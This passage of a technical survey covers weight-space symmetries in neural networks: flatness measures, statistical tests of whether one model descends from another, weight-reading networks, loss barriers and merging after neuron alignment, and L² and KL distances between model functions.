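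Reordering alone establishes that a large distance between weights does not show that two functions differ, so this conclusion holds even though the second premise fails for rescaling. A large distance does not show that the functions are the same either. A small distance is more informative, because outputs depend continuously on weights, but how small it must be to keep outputs close varies across parameter space. For example, adding 0.1 to the first readout weight raises f(1) by 0.1 in A and by 1 in C.

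### Sharp and flat minima

The same reasoning applies to the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. With the loss ½(f(1) − y)² and y = 2, A and C both have zero error. At zero error the Hessian depends only on the gradient of f(1), and its largest eigenvalue is that gradient's squared length. For f(1) = a1·w1 this is a1² + w1², the same quantity as in Toussaint's functional metric, so the largest curvature is 5 for A and 100.04 for C. Rescaling can lower it to 4, where w1 and a1 both equal √2, and can raise it without limit.

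Many researchers have tried to explain generalisation by flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks generalise better at flat minima, which they defined as large connected regions of parameter space with nearly constant error. Weights in a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so they take fewer bits to describe, and by the minimum description length principle a shorter description suggests less overfitting. Two decades later, Keskar and others reported that smaller training batches led to flatter minima and better generalisation.

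Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the rescaling of ReLU networks to argue against three definitions of flatness. One was the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. Rescaling carries a small part of this region along an unbounded orbit, so the volume is infinite for every minimum and all minima are equally flat by this definition. Another was the size of the Hessian, measured by its largest eigenvalue or its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). Rescaling can make both arbitrarily large, and in a deep network it can enlarge many eigenvalues at once.

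The last definition was Keskar's sharpness, essentially the largest rise in loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Network A gives a counterexample when w1 is shrunk to ε and a1 is raised to 2/ε. The function is the same, but a move of length ε now takes w1 to zero and f(1) from 2 to 0, which raises the loss from 0 to 2 however small ε is. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for a variant that measures the largest rise only within a random subspace.

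They also gave an argument that does not need symmetries. The curvature depends on the coordinates used to write the weights. If a programmer stores w1 as u = w1/10, then f(1) = 10·a1·u, and A's largest curvature rises from 5 to 401 although the network is the same. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* makes a similar point about probability. Standard regularised training searches for the most probable weights given the data, but a suitable change of coordinates can make any setting of the weights the most probable.

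These arguments prove that a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one, but not that training finds such minima. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that the minima found by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalise well. Training keeps the scales of neurons within a fairly narrow range, so flatness could still correlate with generalisation in practice.

### Flatness measures that ignore rescaling

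One reply to the objection was to design measures that rescaling cannot change. Zhang and colleagues describe several measures proposed in 2019 that multiply each layer's curvature by the squared norm of that layer's weights. These measures stay the same when every neuron in a layer is rescaled by the same factor, but they can change when the factors differ between neurons. The table shows the difference for the loss above. The layer-wise measure uses only the incoming weights (w1, w2). The neuron-wise measure multiplies the curvature in w1 by w1², which gives a1²·w1².

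| Network | Weight norm | Largest curvature | Layer-wise measure | Neuron-wise measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, −1, 2, 1) | 2.65 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| C: (10, −1, 0.2, 1) | 10.10 | 100.04 | 4.04 | 4 |
| A with both neurons rescaled: (10, −10, 0.2, 0.1) | 14.14 | 100.04 | 8 | 4 |

C is flatter than A by the layer-wise measure but twenty times sharper by the ordinary curvature. The neuron-wise measure equals f(1)² for all three networks, which one can compute without the weights. A's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, so for a fixed loss and dataset, any measure that neither change affects depends only on the function. The learning coefficient from the previous section is also the same for all three networks, ½ for this loss, because rescaling multiplies the volume of low-loss weights by a constant without changing the exponent.

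Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing flatness with P(f), the probability that random starting weights compute the function f. P(f) adds up all the weight vectors that compute f, so it does not depend on which of them training found. A 1998 result by McAllester gives one reason why it might predict generalisation. If f fits all m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

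(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

With a thousand examples and δ = 0.01, a function with probability 10⁻²⁰ has an error of at most about 5%. P(f) depends on the architecture and the distribution of starting weights as well as on the function.

In their experiments on the seven-input problem of Valle Pérez and colleagues, flatness increased with P(f) among the thousand functions that training found most often, and the constant functions had the flattest minima. Flatness was less reliable for image classifiers. It changed substantially from one pass through the data to the next, and it correlated much more weakly with generalisation under some optimisers, including Adam, than under plain stochastic gradient descent. The logarithm of P(f) predicted the test error more consistently, even after rescaling. So flatness gives some information about generalisation, but this information depends on the training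 method and seems to come from a link between flatness and the volume of weights that compute a function.

### What curvature shows about the next training step

A measure that gives A and C the same value cannot show that one gradient step, with the same target and step size, moves f(1) about twenty times as far in C as in A. Suppose the target for f(1) changes from 2 to 2.1, and each network takes one gradient step with a step size of 0.1. In A, the first neuron's weights (w1, a1) change from (1, 2) to (1.02, 2.01), so f(1) becomes 2.05 and the error halves. In C, they change from (10, 0.2) to (10.002, 0.3), so f(1) becomes 3.00 and the error grows to nine times its original size.

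For a loss that is roughly quadratic near its minimum, gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds two divided by the largest curvature. This limit is 0.4 for A and about 0.02 for C, so a step size of 0.1 is safe for A but too large for C. The same gradient lengths determine how sensitive f(1) is to small random errors in the weights, such as those from storing them at low precision.

Curvature and norms are thus useful for questions about training, compressing or perturbing a network. Dinh and colleagues' objection applies to using them to measure how well the function will do on new inputs.

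### Networks that share a starting point

Raw distances between weights become informative when one network starts as a copy of another. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so each neuron keeps its index and most of its role. The two networks share the same arbitrary neuron ordering, so the second premise no longer applies.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measures how much of the similarity between a base model's weights and those of its fine-tuned version depends on this ordering. It shuffles the hidden neurons in the fine-tuned model's feed-forward layers, using pairs from four model families of about seven billion parameters (LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Shuffling lowered the cosine similarity of the weights by between 0.934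 and 0.993, so it must have been close to 1 before. Almost all of the similarity therefore depended on the two models' neurons being in the same order. Independently trained pairs had cosine similarities of only 0.089 and 0.158 without shuffling.

A high cosine between two models' weights is good evidence of a shared history, but not of similar behaviour. To measure distance in function space, Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and is close to it in parameter space. But its predictions diverged more from Llama 2's than the first Llama's did from Amber's, even though those two models were trained independently.

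### Statistical tests of descent

Developers who publish their weights may want to know whether another company built its model from them. Zhu and colleagues turn the argument about neuron order into a statistical test for this. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights, so two models can count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

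The basic test measures the similarity between the two models' weights, then repeatedly reorders the first model's neurons at random and measures the similarity again. If the models are independent, the original order is as arbitrary as the random ones, so its similarity score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The rank therefore gives an exact p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis of independence is true. With 99 reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

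A faster version uses the neuron order directly. For each feed-forward layer, it pairs the neurons of the two models to maximise the similarity of their up weights. The pairing is close to the original numbering for related models and random for independent ones. A rank correlation converts each layer's pairing into a p-value, and a standard formula combines the p-values across layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 69 related and 141 independent pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. For fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, the faster test gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's number format. One of these versions, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. An earlier study by Xu and others found raw Euclidean distance unreliable because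 some related pairs lay farther apart than unrelated ones. The same distance worked in Zhu and colleagues' test, probably because the test compares each pair's distance with the distances that random orderings of that pair produce.

Zhu and colleagues checked for false positives by training two models with the seven-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same data, but with different starting weights and data order. They ran four tests on the models' weights and activations at four points in training. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, and one was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

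A dishonest developer can defeat the exact tests by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test that pairs the two models' neurons once by their gate values and once by their up values. A shuffle that preserves the function has to move a neuron's gate and up values together, so the two pairings still agree in related models. The result is no longer a provably exact p-value, although it behaved like one on the 141 independent model pairs. The test also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

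Zhu and colleagues replaced a feed-forward layer in a fine-tuned model with a new one, which they trained from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs. Their robust test still detected the model. They present this as robustness against evasion, but it also means that the test can detect a layer that imitates another without inheriting its weights. Such imitation is close to learning from another model's outputs, which their null hypothesis counts as independent. Their tests also cannot show whether two related models are parent and child or separate descendants of a third.

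Later tests use quantities that stay the same when neurons are reordered. *Training Leaves Traces* computes products of weight matrices in which the reordering cancels, and its score changed by less than 10⁻⁷ in a test of this. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares spectral properties of the gate matrices. Across 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one in 98.7% of comparisons. With a cut-off of 0.9, the method caught 27 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the unrelated ones. Someone could still hide a model's origin without making its predictions much worse. A deliberate change to the weights lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version to 0.891, just below the cut-off, but raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction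 error, by only 3.08%.

Outputs alone are weaker evidence that one model was derived from another. According to *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by their most probable next tokens, similar behaviour can show that two models' training data overlapped but not how the overlap arose. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) obtains exact tests from a model's answers or text, but these tests require the original model's training data and substantial resources to run.

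### Networks that read other networks' weights

Some researchers train networks to predict properties of another network from its weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes this as treating trained weights as a new kind of data. Possible uses include predicting a model's accuracy without running it and searching large collections of models. The problem from the start of this section applies here too, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

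*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) distinguishes properties of a network's function from properties that stay the same when neurons are reordered. Every property of the function is permutation-invariant, because reordering neurons does not change the function. Weight norm and loss curvature are also permutation-invariant, but they are not properties of the function, since A and C compute the same function and differ in both. The paper proves that the main reader architectures that respect permutations can approximate any continuous property of the function. However, these architectures do not force a reader to learn such a property, and the reader may rely on norms instead.

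Cha and colleagues tested whether this happens. They used neural fields, small networks that each encode one image by mapping a position to a brightness or colour. The readers had to use a field's weights to identify which of six shapes its image showed. A simple reader based on weight statistics was right on 96.7% of 120 test fields. After function-preserving reordering and rescaling, its accuracy fell to 24.2%, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a permutation-invariant reader fell from 96.7% to 20.0%. A reader that instead ran the fields and used their outputs scored 100% both before and after these changes.

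The drop shows that the readers relied on the scale of the weights. They may still work on ordinary fields, because training rarely produces scales as uneven as those in the test, where factors ranged from 1/16 to 16. Normalising each neuron before computing the statistics eliminated the drop and gave 97.5% on both versions. Invariance alone did not guarantee a high score. A reader given the weights in a standard order and scale was perfectly consistent but reached only 71.7%.

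Large language models can also read a network's weights if a prompt lists them. A model that gives the right answer may have worked through the network's calculation, or it may have recognised a statistic, such as a norm, that tends to go with a certain behaviour. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, point out that function-preserving changes to the weights cannot distinguish these explanations, because a statistic that survives the change leads to the same correct answer.

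The alternative is to reorder the readout weights but not the neurons they belong to, which changes the function while preserving the fingerprint. In network A, this gives (1, −1, 1, 2). Each layer still contains the same numbers, so its norm is unchanged, but the network now outputs 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, the reverse of A. A reader that relies on fingerprints within each layer should give the same answer as before, while one that calculates the network's output should give the new answer.

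The check is informative only if some fingerprint predicts the right answer on the original networks. Kumar and Najan had trouble meeting this condition. A frontier model scored 100% on 24 small networks, including the rewired versions, but simple fingerprints did no better than chance there, so the result could not rule out that the model uses fingerprints on other networks. In a collection of 60 image classifiers, norms and other weight statistics did predict accuracy, with an average error 39% lower than guessing the same value for every classifier. The advantage disappeared for classifiers whose activation function was missing from the training examples.

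They therefore built the networks so that a simple rule gave the right answer for 94.8% of inputs without using the pairing between neurons and readout weights. On the inputs where rewiring changed the answer, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0% of the time. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, also mostly followed the rewired function. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen showed no evidence of using the weights. These networks had only eight hidden neurons, few enough for a language model to work through the arithmetic in its reasoning.

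## Aligning two networks before comparing their weights

A fine-tuned model keeps its base model's neuron order, but two networks from separate training runs do not share one. Before comparing their weights, a researcher has to search one network's orbit for the member that best matches the other network. Researchers usually test the match by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two weight vectors.

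### The loss barrier

The points on the line between θ₁ and θ₂ are the weight vectors (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. If L is the loss on a chosen dataset, the loss barrier is the largest excess over the interpolated loss of the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] }

Two trained networks of similar loss are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. A mode here is a low-loss solution that training finds.

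The loss here is the squared error summed over x = 1 and x = −1, with A's function as the target. Networks A and B compute the same function, so both have zero loss. Their midpoint, (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5), has zero incoming weights, so it outputs zero for every input. Its loss is 2² + 1² = 5, the highest on the line between A and B, so the barrier is 5. Swapping B's neurons turns B into A and removes the barrier.

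The midpoint between A and C is (5.5, −1, 1.1, 1), which outputs 6.05 at x = 1 instead of 2. The barrier is about 16.4. Swapping C's neurons lowers the barrier to about 1.5, but only rescaling removes it. Whether a barrier disappears therefore depends on which symmetries the search includes.

Unlike weight distance, the barrier does not change when one rescales both networks in the same way, because the rescaling applies to every point on the line without changing the function each point computes.

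### The single-basin conjecture

Researchers first found linear connectivity between networks with a common start. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes experiments from 2020 in which Frankle and others trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. For standard image classifiers, the two copies were linearly connected if they separated after a short period of joint training. Research from 2018 had found curved paths of low loss between networks with different starting weights, but the straight lines between those networks usually crossed high loss barriers.

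In 2021, Entezari and others conjectured that the loss barriers between trained networks come from differences in neuron order. They proposed that one can reorder the neurons of most networks found by stochastic gradient descent so that no barrier remains between any two of these networks. The reordered networks would all lie in a single basin, a region of low loss without internal barriers.

Part of their evidence was a statistical similarity between the barriers separating independently trained networks and those separating one network from random reorderings of itself. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) point out that many separate basins, each with its own reordered copies, could produce the same result. They looked for more direct evidence by searching for the reordering itself.

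### Searching for the right neuron order

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three search algorithms. One of them, activation matching, runs both networks on the training data and lists each neuron's activations. In each layer, it then pairs A's neurons with B's to maximize the sum of the inner products between paired lists. On the two probe inputs, A's neurons have the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B's have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Pairing them in order gives a sum of 0 and pairing them crosswise gives 2, so the algorithm swaps B's neurons. Finding the best one-to-one pairing from a table of scores is a linear assignment problem, which standard methods solve exactly and quickly. Activation matching can treat each layer separately.

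Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that maximises the inner product of the two complete weight vectors, which for A and B is 2 as listed and 7 after the swap. In deeper networks, a weight matrix between two hidden layers depends on the order of both, so the layers no longer separate. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm finds an approximate solution:

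1. Start with the neurons in their listed order.
2. Pick a layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. This leaves a linear assignment problem, which the algorithm solves exactly.
3. Go through the remaining layers in the same way, and repeat until no layer changes.

The search can stop at an order that no change to a single layer improves, even if changing two layers together would improve it. The search took 3 seconds for an MLP with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a common image classifier.

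The last algorithm learns the order by minimising the loss of the midpoint network. Gradient descent cannot adjust an order in small steps, so the algorithm keeps an auxiliary set of weights that can vary continuously. At each step it finds the reordering of the second network closest to these weights, measures the midpoint's loss with that reordering, and applies the gradient to the auxiliary weights as if the reordered network had not replaced them. This is called a straight-through estimator. The algorithm gave the lowest barriers of the three but needed far more computation.

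### Width and a counterexample

All three algorithms removed the barrier between MLPs trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The result that drew most attention was for ResNet20, an image network with skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Weight matching left a barrier at the standard width, but the barrier fell to zero as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the layers. They believed this was the first such result for independently trained ResNets. Aligning two ResNet50 models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reduced the barrier between them by 67%.

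Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that the failure in narrow networks may occur because the search misses a good order, or because the networks differ by some transformation other than a reordering. They suspect that a more general linear map relates the activations of two trained networks, and that this map becomes a permutation only as the width goes to infinity.

Connectivity also depended on how the networks were trained. It was absent early in training and emerged gradually, and MLPs on MNIST failed to connect when the learning rate was too low for stochastic gradient descent or too high for Adam. The ResNet20 models used LayerNorm instead of the usual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation generally fails when weights are averaged, because the activations of the averaged network vary too little. Recomputing the normalisation statistics helps, and REPAIR resets the mean and spread of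 each activation to values interpolated from the two original networks. But such a correction changes the merged network, so a low loss afterwards does not show that the straight line itself had no barrier.

Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, trained 1,600 MLPs on CIFAR-10 and merged them with a third party's version of the code. They could not reproduce a zero barrier in accuracy and found a much larger drop in performance than the original paper reported. This suggests that whether merging succeeds depends on the details of the set-up. It does not contradict the result for wide ResNets, because their networks had hidden layers of at most 512 neurons and no skip connections.

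Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks that no reordering of neurons can connect. The task is to recognise points with x1 < 0 and x2 > 0, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons. One network tests x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both compute −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x2) on these inputs. Yet a loss barrier remains for all four combinations of neuron orders, because reordering moves neurons within a layer and cannot move a test from one layer to another.

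The counterexample does not refute the conjecture, because Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand and the conjecture covers only solutions that gradient descent finds. They conclude that linear connectivity depends on the training procedure, not on the architecture alone. The example also proves that a barrier can remain under every reordering even when two networks compute the same function.

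### Adding rotations and attention heads

Reordering alone had left substantial barriers between transformers. In 2025, Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to the other symmetries of the architecture. After rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm, they aligned the residual stream, the feed-forward layers and the attention heads.

All blocks share one residual stream, so the alignment uses a single rotation or reflection O for the whole model. Let R₁ and R₂ hold each model's weights that read from or write to the stream, with one column per stream coordinate. The aim is to bring R₂O as close as possible to R₁. Multiplying by O does not change the size of R₂, so minimising the squared distance is equivalent to maximising the inner product of R₁ and R₂O. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution:

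1. A singular value decomposition writes R₂ᵀR₁ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections) and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values.
2. The inner product then equals the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of VᵀOᵀU.
3. VᵀOᵀU is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when this matrix is the identity, which gives O = UVᵀ.

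Each feed-forward layer gets its own permutation. After the rotation has put both models in the same coordinates, the score for pairing two neurons is the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights. For a fixed rotation, finding the permutation with the highest total score is a linear assignment problem. But the best rotation depends on how the neurons and heads are paired, so the algorithm alternates between updating the rotation and updating the pairings. For vision transformers, the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

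The algorithm compares attention heads by their query-key and value-output products, which the invertible changes inside a head do not affect. For each pair of heads, one from each model, it sums the squared differences between the corresponding products. It then finds the one-to-one pairing of heads with the smallest total.

Theus and colleagues also use a learned version that starts from this solution. Each step measures the training loss at a random point between 40% and 60% of the way along the line, then uses the gradient of that loss to adjust the rotation and the permutations. The second model's weights change only through these symmetries, so it still computes its original function.

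### Barriers between transformers

Theus and colleagues used small models in their experiments. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They also trained two GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus, a collection of books. All the models had 6 layers and 8 heads, and the residual stream had width 256 in the vision transformers and 512 in the language models. The table gives the barriers on test data.

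| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with the stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with the stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Replacing the rotation of the stream with a reordering raised the barrier in all three cases, so the rotation clearly helps. Theus and colleagues did not remove the head matching or the feed-forward permutations separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. Learned matching left the head and neuron orders found by weight matching essentially unchanged, and almost all of its improvement came from a modest correction to the rotation.

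Alignment did not reduce the loss barrier between the language models to zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the remaining barrier of 0.41 means that perplexity at the worst point is about 1.5 times the value expected from the two endpoints. Without alignment, the factor is about 77.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* lists the lack of tests on larger language models as a limitation. A follow-up, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (June 2026), extends learned matching to independently trained language models of up to about a billion parameters. It reports that the aligned models allow "meaningful linear interpolation", which is a weaker claim than a zero barrier.

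The follow-up transforms both models instead of only one. For reorderings, rotations and the invertible changes inside heads, this cannot reduce the lowest achievable barrier. Undoing the first model's transformation at every point on the line between the two models changes none of the functions along it, and leaves a line with only the second model transformed. Any benefit from applying these symmetries to both models must therefore come from making the search easier.

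### AdamW and Muon

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update nearly orthogonal, so the update is about equally strong in all directions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the choice between these optimizers affects connectivity.

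Their theory uses earlier results on which solutions each optimiser can converge to. If the shrinkage has strength κ, every weight in AdamW's solutions is within 1/κ of zero, while the largest singular value of each matrix in Muon's solutions is at most 1/κ. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they prove that if the layer is wide enough, the zero-loss solutions within one optimiser's limit form a connected set, though the paths between them may be curved. The sets for AdamW and Muon can overlap or be separate, depending on the data and κ.

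For a narrow network with two hidden neurons, Zhang, Kim and colleagues construct a dataset on which AdamW and Muon find solutions in disconnected parts of the zero-loss set. Every path between these solutions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least 1/2.

The difference was small in GPT-2-style language models of about 30 million parameters, trained on five text datasets and aligned with the method of Theus and colleagues. The barrier on the straight line between two models ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 when both were trained with AdamW and from 0.18 to 0.43 when both were trained with Muon. The Muon barrier was lower on every dataset, but never by more than 0.08. Allowing the path one bend, at a third weight vector trained for the purpose, reduced all the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

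A path with one bend also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, each with about 50 million parameters. The ends had losses of 3.51 and 3.48, and the loss at the measured points between them never exceeded 3.55. The singular values changed steadily along the path, from AdamW's pattern with a few very large values to Muon's more even one. In these experiments, the optimiser had a much clearer effect on the structure of the weight matrices than on connectivity. But a low-loss path with a bend is weaker evidence than a straight one, and it does not establish that the two models lie in a single basin in the sense of the 2021 conjecture.

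### Interpreting low and high barriers

A zero barrier means that, after alignment, the loss on a particular dataset stays low along the straight line between the two networks. The two functions can still differ. On a dataset that contains only x = −1, for example, every network on the line from A to D has zero loss, so the barrier is zero although A and D compute different functions. Two classifiers with the same average loss can likewise make mistakes on different images.

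A zero barrier also does not show that the networks work in the same way internally. Learned matching optimizes a transformation to lower the loss between the models, and in the vision transformers the rotation alone has 32,640 continuous parameters. The barriers in the table come from test images, so overfitting alone does not explain the result. It shows that the two sets of weights have a compatible arrangement, which is some evidence of similar structure, but it does not identify what any neuron or head does.

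Networks along the path may also not fit the original architecture. According to Zhang, Kim and colleagues, the alignment method stores each attention head as its query-key and value-output products. The average of two such products can have twice the rank of either, in which case a head of the original width could not produce it.

The single-basin conjecture also requires one arrangement to work for all networks at once, not just for each pair. Crisostomi used the weight matching of Git Re-Basin to align a network with a second one, then with a third, and finally with its own original weights. Consistent matches would have returned the network to those weights, but it ended up in a different basin, about 41 away in Euclidean distance. His method guarantees consistency by giving each network one permutation into a shared order, and it improved accuracy by up to 20% when merging five models.

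A barrier that remains after alignment is even harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a better alignment. Three layers of 512 neurons have about 10^3,498 possible orders, too many for any algorithm to try. For the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, learned matching removed the barrier within two passes through the data when it started from the weight-matching solution. When it started without prior matching, a barrier remained after fifteen passes, although a zero-barrier alignment existed. Because a search can miss such an alignment, Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

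Some barriers may still reflect real differences between the weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied transformers trained from different random starts, ranging from a two-layer model to Pythia-70m, a small language model. It found that a rotation could match their activations, but a search over head orders, neuron orders, rotations and rescalings could not match their weights. The paper's explanation is that different parameter settings of a component can produce the same outputs, as in the hand-built pair of networks that test x1 and x2 in different layers. Because the failure to match the weights also comes from a search, it supports this explanation but does not prove that no alignment exists.

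### Averaging models in practice

The main practical use of linear connectivity is model averaging, or merging. It works best for models with a shared base, whose neurons already correspond. Developers often fine-tune a model several times with different settings and average the resulting weights to make a "model soup". To combine different skills, they subtract the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's and add the differences, called task vectors, back to the base. When he wrote his thesis, Crisostomi estimated that about 30% of the models on one public leaderboard for open language models were made by merging.

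Juneja and others found in 2022 that loss barriers can appear even between models fine-tuned from the same base, so alignment may be useful for these models too. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses rotations to match the attention layers of fine-tuned language and vision models before merging them.

Averaging two networks' weights can give a different function from averaging their outputs. A and B compute the same function, so averaging their outputs leaves it unchanged, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero. Ainsworth and colleagues compared the two approaches using two ResNet20s trained on different parts of CIFAR-100. The first saw 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and the second saw the rest. Averaging their weights after weight matching gave a network with a lower test loss than either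 original, but not a higher accuracy. Averaging their outputs worked better but required running both networks on every image.

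## Measuring distance between functions

To measure how far apart two networks' functions are, one has to compare their outputs on each input and combine the gaps into one number. A loss barrier does not show this distance. Reordering or rescaling neurons never changes the distance, but it does depend on the choice of inputs and on how the gap between two outputs is measured.

### The L² distance

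The L² distance, which Benjamin and colleagues used in their 2018 experiments, starts from a probability distribution over inputs. The distance between two functions f and g is the root of their mean squared gap:

‖f − g‖ = √( E[ |f(x) − g(x)|² ] )

Here E is the average over inputs x from the distribution, and |·| is the Euclidean length if a network has several outputs. In practice, one estimates this average from N probe inputs:

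‖f − g‖² ≈ (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|²

Networks A and D differ by 3x when x is positive and agree when x is negative, so their L² distance depends on where the inputs lie.

| Inputs, spread evenly | L² distance from A to D |
|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0 |
| From −1 to 1 | 1.22 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1.73 |
| From 0 to 10 | 17.3 |

None of these is the true distance between A and D. A distance of zero means only that the functions agree wherever the distribution assigns probability.

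A sample can also miss rare inputs. Suppose one input in a thousand is 1 and the rest are −1. The L² distance from A to D is then 3·√0.001, or about 0.095. But 300 random probes contain no positive input about 74% of the time, and the estimated distance is then exactly zero.

A benchmark is also a finite set of probe inputs. Two models that give identical answers to all its questions may differ on any other question, so their agreement does not establish that they compute the same function. It is good evidence that they will agree on similar questions, but only weak evidence that they will agree on different kinds.

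### KL divergence between language models

At each position, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual way to compare two such distributions, p and q, for the same context is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t)·ln( p(t)/q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

Averaging the KL divergence between two models' output distributions over many contexts gives one number for the pair. This average is zero only if the two distributions are equal in every context tested. KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two distributions usually changes its value and the triangle inequality can fail.

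KL divergence also differs from counting how often two models' top answers disagree. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and p is (0.51, 0.49). If q is (0.49, 0.51), the top token changes, but KL(p ‖ q) is only 0.0008. If q is (0.99, 0.01), the top token stays the same, but KL(p ‖ q) is 1.57 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.62. Which measure is more useful depends on how people use the model. If they always take the most probable token, only the top answer matters. If they sample, the full distribution matters, because the second token appears 49% of the time under p and 1% of the time under (0.99, 0.01).

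Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models compute similar functions. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly can disagree on as many as 20% of them, which happens when they never fail on the same question. Even if they fail on the same questions, they may give different wrong answers.

For whole texts, KL(p ‖ q) is the average of ln p(x) − ln q(x) over texts x generated by p. Comparing a thousand models this way would require new texts from each. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) instead uses one fixed set of texts and lists the log-probability that each model assigns to every text. After centring, the squared Euclidean distance between two models' lists approximates their KL divergence, up to a constant factor. The approximation works for similar models because the KL divergence between two close distributions is about half the variance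 of ln(p/q). It cannot be accurate for very different models, because KL divergence depends on the order in which the models are compared, while squared distance does not.

The fixed texts are again a choice of probes, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) discusses how the estimate depends on them. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) applies the method to responses to prompts and resamples the prompts to obtain confidence intervals. These intervals reflect the variation from sampling similar prompts, but not the effect of switching to a different kind of prompt.

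### From a small weight change to an output change

For a small change in the weights, derivatives can predict the change in the function. The table of derivatives whose rank is the functional dimension is called the Jacobian, J. If δ is the change in the weights, then

f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Jδ

The squared length of the output change is therefore about δᵀJᵀJδ, and we can estimate the squared L² distance by dividing this by the number of probes. Toussaint called the matrix JᵀJ the parameter metric.

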